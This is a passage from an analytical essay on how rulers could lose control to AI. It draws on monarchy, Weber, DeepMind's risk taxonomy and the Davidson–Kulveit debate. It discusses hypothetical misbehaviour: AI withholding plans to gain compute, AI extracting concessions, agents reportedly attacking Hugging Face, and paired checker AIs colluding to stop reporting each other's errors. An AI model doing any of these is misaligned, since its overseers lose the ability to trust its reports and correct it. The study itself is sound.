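A critic in the same discussion replied that monarchs did not lose this power peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament, and his opponents rebelled and beheaded him. James II also defied Parliament and lost his throne to a successor who accepted tighter limits. In France, revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. When Parliament later asked British kings to give up the rest of their powers, the kings knew they might be overthrown or killed if they refused. The critic concludes that the equivalent for AI would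 be a violent takeover of some countries, after which others surrendered peacefully.

The critic is right that people wanted this power and fought for it. But the example also helps explain why nominal rulers don't recover the power they have lost. Queen Anne refused to approve a bill in 1708, and no British monarch has done so since. A king who tried it today would face opposition from ministers, members of Parliament and voters who want to keep making such decisions themselves. An AI with no goals would not resist, so the council should find it easier to regain power than the King would, unless officials or suppliers who had gained from the AI resisted on its behalf.

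The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, are a closer match for a ruler who depends on a subordinate. An official called the mayor of the palace originally ran the royal household. Several kings came to the throne as children and needed someone to govern for them. By the late seventh century the mayors commanded armies and controlled much of the royal patronage. Einhard, Charlemagne's biographer, describes the last of these kings as men with long hair and an empty title, who gave ambassadors answers that others had taught them. In 751 the mayor Pepin the Short deposed Childeric III and took the crown.

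Einhard served Pepin's family and had reason to make the kings it replaced look useless. Even allowing for that, the mayors clearly wanted power and used their office to get it. But the kings' dependence on them began partly because some kings were children who could not govern, and no mayor had to arrange that. This fits the view that dependence can develop for ordinary reasons and then serve somebody's ambition. If the mayors had not wanted power, a capable adult king might have taken back the army, though he would still have had to learn to command it.

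Max Weber's account of officials supports the structural view more than either monarchy does. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he compares a ruler facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. He thought even an absolute monarch was weak against their superior knowledge. In his example, Frederick the Great of Prussia's orders to abolish serfdom failed because officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

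The officials did, in part, want the power that Frederick lost. Weber writes that officials protect their position by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. An AI with no goals would have no reason to do that, and the council could question it at any hour, copy it and test the copy. But a ruler can be an amateur even when the expert hides nothing. If the council asked why the system had passed over a candidate and received an accurate 4,000-page explanation, the council would still have to trust somebody to tell it what mattered.

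Weber also observed that a bureaucracy will work for whoever gains control of it. An occupying army can keep the existing officials and replace only those at the top. An AI without goals would work for a new controller at least as readily. If a ruler tried to replace it, a rival faction could offer to keep it running.

### What a way back would cost the ruler

A sceptic can reply that all these obstacles have known remedies, which a prudent ruler would prepare in advance. The council could maintain a second AI system, keep some human staff in practice, and regularly run parts of the service without AI. Each would preserve its fallback, but each also creates a particular problem for a ruler who automated because he feared his subordinates.

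The ruler would probably like the second system best, because it needs the fewest people. During the removal of Claude, a senior Pentagon official likewise told Military Times that developers should not rely on a single tool. To be ready, the second system would need real work, perhaps permanently managing a tenth of the provinces. The council would have to give another supplier its secrets and pay for two sets of engineers. Even then, it would have nobody who could police the country if both systems failed.

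Retained staff would fill that gap if they had enough practice. Gan and Gan describe how American regulators require such practice in other fields. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to stay active, and one who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. In the model organisation with the best checker, keeping enough skill in reserve to catch half of all errors during any failure adds about 15 percent to the lowest achievable cost.

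A regime may also keep enough people but not the ones it needs. Gan and Gan give the example of a large machine-learning conference where submissions rose by about 60 percent in a year. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 32 percent. In the same way, a council could keep 5,000 patrol officers but nobody able to coordinate them across a province. It would be tempted to do this, because commanders who can coordinate 5,000 armed officers without the AI can also use them against the council.

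Regular trials would show whether the reserve worked. The council might turn the AI off in one province for a fortnight every quarter. Efforts to keep people in practice can achieve little without such a measurement. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually.

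If skills return after a few weeks without AI, as the Norwegian results suggest they might, a one-day trial would make the reserve look worse than it is. If officers know the date in advance, they can prepare, and the reserve will look better. The council would learn most from a surprise trial of several weeks. But such a trial would also give local commanders practice at governing without the centre, and let every rival see how the regime copes without AI.

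These costs can outweigh the benefit even for a ruler who understands the danger. In the exit example, suppose that a small academy costs 1 a year and slows the rise in the cost of leaving from 8 a year to 2. Leaving would then be worthwhile for ten years. If the ruler left after five, he would pay 20 to regain something worth 30, and after subtracting 5 for the academy he would be 5 better off than if he had been unable to leave. But if the academy's graduates raised the chance of a coup by 3 percentage points over those five years, and staying in office was worth 200 to him, his expected loss would be 6, which is more than the 5 he would gain. He would therefore close the academy, even though he knew he might never be able to do without the AI again.

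## Would aligning the AI remove the risk?

A ruler who has closed his last police academy can still try to align his AI. Better training could remove the danger of losing control if that danger comes from a difference between what the AI pursues and what its makers intend. But if it comes from how rival governments, suppliers and AI systems respond to one another, the ruler could lose control even if engineers trained every system well.

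### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. It groups risks by the kind of measure that would prevent them. In *misuse*, a user deliberately tells an AI system to do harm that its developer did not intend. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly does such harm. In a *mistake*, the system does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that needed maintenance. *Structural risks* come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. A harm is structural if no change to a single person's behaviour, or to a single system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented it.

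If the council's AI held back a patrol plan to get more computing capacity, it would be misaligned with its developers' intentions, and correcting the misalignment would end the problem. The drift in the detention standard is harder to classify. It resembles a mistake, because nothing available to the AI shows that its records leave out wrongful detentions, but it takes years, and Shah and colleagues limit mistakes to short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm. It is not a structural risk either, because adding the missing records to one system would stop it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything.

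Rivalry between states fits the structural definition much better. If two countries each stopped asking human officers to approve military decisions because the other had become faster, neither could end the race by correcting its own AI. Two ministries inside one country might race too, but the council could order both to restore human approval. An autocrat can therefore settle some conflicts that would be structural among equals, if he knows about them.

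Whether aligning the AI would remove the risk also depends on what counts as one system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) mentions the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR called this a misalignment incident because agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack and still took part. One agent wrote that its peers were doing it. Correcting that agent alone would probably not have stopped the others, which makes the harm look structural. But if they were all copies of one model, retraining that model would have corrected them all.

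DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intends. If a supplier built a secret loyalty into the council's AI, the system would behave as the supplier intended, so the harm to the council would be neither misuse nor misalignment.

The test can also lead people to overlook a useful remedy. Suppose an AI with goals extracted concessions from the council. Aligning it would have prevented this, so the harm counts as misalignment, even though keeping the old staff would also have reduced it. For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues recommend using the measures for each kind of risk involved. They leave structural risks out of their plan because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply. Calling a danger structural therefore shifts much of the responsibility for it from the developer to governments and the public.

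### Why Davidson expects leaders to keep control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose power once a state no longer needs their labour. But he finds it hard to see how the people leading states and AI companies would lose theirs unless AI was misaligned. By his count, only dozens of people control the leading countries and companies. If researchers had solved alignment, these people could ask a truthful, superintelligent assistant where their policies were heading, and they would have strong reason to act if it predicted catastrophe.

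He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no calculation.

Rival leaders would still have to cooperate, and Davidson expects them to because they deal with each other repeatedly. Game theorists call this an *iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two rulers decide each year whether human officers must approve their AI's military decisions. If both keep the officers, each ruler gets 3 points. If both remove them, each gets 1. If only one removes them, that ruler gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, each ruler does better by removing the officers, whatever the other does.

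This can change if the rulers face the same choice every year. Suppose each ruler keeps the officers until the other removes them, and never restores them afterwards. Let *d* be how much a ruler values next year compared with this one. Keeping the officers is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while removing them is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping them is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. A ruler who values next year at 90 percent of this year gets 30 by keeping them and 14 by removing them. A ruler who expects to fall soon and values next year at 40 percent of this year gets 5 by keeping them and about 5.7 by removing them.

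Each ruler must also be able to check what the other has done. Davidson points out that one country's AI might have to inspect the other's training data and code to verify a promise. The other country might refuse because the inspecting AI could pass on secrets.

Another participant in the discussion agreed that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why current leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Davidson replied that he thought advisers were more likely to give too little warning about a future much worse than it could have been than about everyone dying or losing all power.

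The council would need more than a truthful AI. Suppose its AI notices 80 percent of serious problems and honestly reports 90 percent of those it notices, and the council acts on half the reports. The council then corrects 36 percent of the problems. Making the AI completely honest would raise this only to 40 percent. If the council acted on 80 percent of the reports, it would correct about 58 percent of the problems without any change to the AI.

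### Aligned to the state or to its head

Kulveit's reply to Davidson disputes the idea that a few dozen people control states and large companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more a servant of the institution than its master, and he expects an institution's AI to be aligned with its interests rather than with those of its head. He also questions why formal power should keep producing real power, and gives the British monarchy as an example of a case where it didn't.

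He sees two possibilities for the United States. If government AI systems serve the state in general, the people at the top could end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems serve the president personally, the country moves from a republic towards a dictatorship. He expects both the state and its citizens to resist that change.

The council could face the same choice. Suppose its statutes require its head to retire at 75, and its engineers have trained the AI to uphold the statutes. At 74, the head orders the AI to draft a secret exception for him. The AI declines, tells the other eight members and puts the choice of a successor on the next agenda. It has no ambitions and is aligned with the statutes, as its engineers intended, but it is misaligned with the head's intentions, and he will lose his office.

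Davidson asks what would make government AI side with the state against its leaders, and why the leaders would not anticipate this and change its goals. He also asks why an AI aligned to the state would not pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. A dictator who could have the system retrained on his own authority would have a good chance of avoiding the trap. The head of a council might not, because the other members may like the retirement rule. But in that case, control would only pass from him to the eight other members.

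All nine leaders would lose control only if they could not change the rules even when they disliked the result. Suppose changing any rule that governs the AI takes six votes, and every rule benefits at least four leaders. If they vote on the rules one at a time, those four can block each change, so every rule survives even if all nine would prefer to scrap the whole set. The AI would then faithfully serve an institution that none of its leaders could control.

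Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit grants that his conclusion would not follow if an aligned AI did what humanity would want after ideal reflection. He means an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. Davidson answered that even by this lower standard he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. They still disagree under the shared definition because Davidson expects leaders to use aligned AI to protect themselves, while Kulveit doubts that leaders have enough control to do so.

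### Bargains that leaders make knowingly

Leaders might also knowingly give up later control for power now. One of Kulveit's co-authors raised this possibility in the same discussion and added that once some leaders do this, others may have to follow, because a leader who loses to his rivals today will have no influence left to protect. The co-author also doubted that leaders would easily agree to stop, since there is often no clearly right way to divide the gains from cooperating.

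Davidson suspected that this story assumed misalignment, because a leader could hand control to an aligned AI that represented his interests. The co-author insisted that it did not, since a leader can face a choice in which every option is bad. He said his true objection was that the safest systems may perform much worse than others, so competition could keep people from using aligned AI even after researchers had learned to build it.

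Suppose the council is at war and can choose between an aligned system and a faster one. It has a 30 percent chance of losing the war with the aligned system and a 15 percent chance with the faster one. If it wins with the faster system, however, there is a 10 percent chance that it later loses control to the AI. The council therefore has a 70 percent chance of staying in power with the aligned system and about a 77 percent chance with the faster one. A council that cares only about staying in power would choose the faster system.

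If the council later lost control, the immediate cause would be a misaligned AI, and using the aligned system would have prevented that. But the war made the misaligned system worth choosing, so getting councils to choose differently would require making the aligned system perform better or the war less likely.

### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the view he was criticising. He began with AI that does not seek power but is somewhat misaligned. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for customers. People who use the misaligned systems gain an advantage over their neighbours, although the systems spend most of the resources they control on things of no value to anyone. People come to believe this is acceptable, or that the distant future doesn't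 matter, because these beliefs justify what they already do.

There are hundreds of leaders who might stop this. Davidson supposes that they distrust each other, expect to live comfortably whatever happens, and increasingly deny that anything is being lost. He thinks this scenario is possible but doubts that beliefs would change so much, partly because he expects older generations to still be alive.

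He then assumed that researchers had solved alignment. Companies might still not offer truthful AI, because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. A company unwilling to admit this could deceive itself too, leaving even its owners without an honest adviser. Governments might want AI that justified their rivalries. Nobody would then receive the warning that Davidson's argument relies on.

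He found this more convincing than he had expected but still didn't think the risk was large. He suggested that because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, it might also be truthful on other subjects. Employees would also want truthful AI and could run it internally even if the company didn't sell it. These arguments may reassure a company more than the council. People can check whether a patrol arrived on time, but they can't yet check whether the country will still obey the council in twenty years, and the members may prefer an optimistic forecast.

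Davidson gives another reason to doubt that AI would remain slightly misaligned for long. Developers could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If these systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they could help build better ones, which would make faster progress. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would again be power-seeking AI. He accepts that slight misalignment might last, since people might find it hard to specify what they want or might not choose to make AI truthful. A council satisfied with its system's reports might never ask for alignment research.

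### What "aligned" could mean for the council

Suppose the council orders its AI to arrest 200 strike leaders. The AI estimates a 40 percent chance that the arrests will cause an uprising the council would not survive. The regime's statutes also require a judge's warrant, which the council does not have. An aligned AI's response would depend on what it serves.

| What the AI serves | Its response to the order | Effect on the council | Danger that remains |
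|---|---|---|---|
| The council's instructions | Arrests all 200 | Gets what it ordered, and may fall | Bad orders and missing information |
| The council's considered interests | Warns the council and plans a safer way to end the strike | Stays in power more easily | Effective repression of the public |
| The institution | Waits for a judge's warrant | Cannot break its own rules | Rules that no leader can change |
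| The public | Refuses, unless the arrests would protect people | Loses an enforcer against its opponents | Whoever defines the public's interests |

An AI that served the council's considered interests would remove much of the danger to the council, but it could be the worst of the four for everyone else. If it lowered the chance of an uprising from 40 to 2 percent by quietly detaining 20 organisers, the council would be safer, but the strikers would have lost their best opportunity to be heard. A faction that automated so that soldiers could no longer refuse its orders would not choose an AI that served the public.

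Davidson argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI can increase people's effective control, because the AI may be better than they are at getting what they want. On this view, a ruler loses little when he stops choosing governors himself, as long as the AI picks the ones he would have wanted if he had better information. Davidson thinks refusing such help could be a grave mistake.

But a council may have no single goal. Großmann cites the researcher Peter Eckersley, who uses results from the theory of collective choice to argue that no single objective can meet every reasonable requirement. A classic voting problem shows the difficulty. Suppose three of the nine members rank arrests first, negotiation second and a curfew third. Another three rank negotiation first, a curfew second and arrests third. The last three rank a curfew first, arrests second and negotiation third.

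Suppose a council prefers arrests to negotiation, negotiation to a curfew, and a curfew to arrests, each by six votes to three. If it first compares arrests with negotiation, a curfew wins the final vote. If it first compares negotiation with a curfew, arrests win. An AI told to do what the council wants would need a rule for choosing among the three, and the person who wrote that rule would have made the decision.

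### Whether aligned systems are enough

An AI can also change the wishes of the people it serves, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. After five years of slightly harsh recommendations, the council may regard a detention standard of 56 as normal, although the standard began at 50. If an AI carefully asked the members what they wanted, they would say 56, and an AI that provided it would be perfectly aligned with their present wishes.

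Großmann also argues that people should judge alignment by a target fixed in advance, because they can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards. The AI would fail the council's first-year standard, and someone would notice the drift. But the council may have good reasons to change its mind, for example after a wave of kidnappings. It would have to decide which of its new opinions came from events and which from the AI, and even an honest AI might not be able to tell them apart.

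Großmann argues that even if the target were fixed, nobody could guarantee that a complex AI would always meet it. He cites proofs that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently general system, whether it would behave as intended on every possible input. He accepts that the proofs concern worst cases and that engineers can verify some restricted systems. The same limits apply to ordinary software, which people test and then use without a complete proof of safety. Because of these limits, no certificate could let the council stop checking the AI, though steady improvement is still possible.

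Rare failures may matter more in practice. The council's AI makes 10,000 decisions a month, or 1.2 million in ten years. If one decision in a million is seriously wrong and the errors are independent, there is about a 70 percent chance of at least one serious error in that time. The council would survive a wrongly refused permit, but it might not survive an attack on a neighbouring country that nobody had ordered.

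Großmann's final claim is that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems can form a group that behaves badly. One of his examples is predictive policing. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. The police patrol only the district with more recorded crimes and record one crime there each day. After 100 days, the records show 111 crimes in that district and 10 in the other, although every entry is accurate. This is a serious flaw, but engineers could correct it within a single system by comparing crimes recorded per day of patrol. The example shows that obeying a poor target is dangerous, which few supporters of alignment would deny.

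Großmann's evidence about groups of AI systems is more relevant to the claim. He cites a study by Shen and colleagues, who used models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Organisations of several models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but behaved less ethically by those principles. In another study he cites, agents that tended to conform could drive a whole population towards the opposite of their own default opinion. Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies therefore show that present safety training may not carry over to groups, but not whether better alignment would.

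*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion that an audit of any one agent would miss. This might happen if the council kept two systems to check each other, and engineers rewarded each system for accurate work and for having few errors reported against it. When one reported an error, the other would start to look harder for errors in return, and both would learn to stop reporting. An auditor who tested each system alone would find accurate work. Only a comparison of their reports over time would show that they had stopped reporting each other's errors.

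Again, whether those systems were aligned depends on the definition. They met the targets their engineers set but defeated the council's purpose in having two systems. *Institutional AI* also names two other problems, that models may develop their own goals and that they may override safety principles to pursue them. Better alignment of each model would address both, so only collusion directly supports the claim that aligned systems are not enough.

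Supporters of alignment would face a harder case if every system served its user's considered interests. Großmann reports an argument that AI can overwhelm institutions by making comments, applications and filings very easy to produce. Suppose the police detain 2,000 people a month and only 100 used to appeal, because an appeal took days to write. With AI help, all 2,000 appeal, and many have good grounds. The review office can read 100 files by hand, so it gives the rest to its own AI, and soon nobody regularly compares the detention records with the people in the cells.

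Each detainee's AI helped its user, and the office's AI processed the files as its managers wished. Changing any one of these AIs would have made almost no difference. Adding reviewers or requiring people to read a random sample of appeals would have helped. An honest adviser could recommend either, but somebody would still have to pay for it and make the office comply.

### Matching the remedy to the danger

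If the council fears that its AI has goals of its own, the most direct remedies are better training and audits. Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals, using other AI systems to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they also limit the damage the model could do by treating it as a company would treat an employee it does not fully trust. For the council, this would mean the system could not extend its own access to weapons or erase its logs. Institutional limits would help by reducing the harm the council would suffer if it refused a threat, but they would not remove the AI's goals.

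Errors in what the AI learns require a different kind of audit. Inspectors could find nothing wrong with the model's goals while the detention records remained incomplete, so the council would still need its random checks of police stations. Somebody also needs the authority to correct the records when doing so embarrasses a minister, so even this technical repair depends partly on the institution.

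Training the AI more thoroughly would do little to stop a ruler from using it against the public, and might make him more effective. Citizens would need courts, elections or other institutions able to stop him, and those institutions would need a way to make the AI obey them. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* concludes that giving each person an AI loyal to them would help, but that people would also need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. For example, a detainee with an excellent AI lawyer would still need a judge who can order his release.

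Formal rights alone might not last. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people who own everything in an AI economy to the pre-industrial landed aristocracy, which owned almost all the capital and controlled politics but lost its dominance in the industrial economy. A constitution that gave citizens a share of the AI's profits could fail similarly if they could not enforce it.

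Laws about whom a military AI must obey require both kinds of remedy. Suppose a statute forbids the AI to fire on a crowd without a judge's order. The statute works only if the judge is independent of the council and the AI refuses unlawful orders. If each condition holds 80 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the protection works 64 percent of the time. Perfecting only the AI or only the judge's independence would raise this to 80 percent. Shah and colleagues note that techniques for aligning a model to any chosen target would also let governments regulate AI by standards that are hard to state exactly. Somebody would still have to choose those standards. *Alignment is social* argues that people agree on what is acceptable through social processes and institutions, and asks how to bring AI into them.

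Guarding against secret loyalties and hidden bargaining goals requires both an audit of the system and a second supplier. A ruler has selfish reasons to pay for the audit, since it protects him. He has much less reason to accept an independent judge or an AI that refuses his orders. People who want those limits on his power would have to secure them while he still needs human officers, who can refuse to serve unless he accepts the limits.
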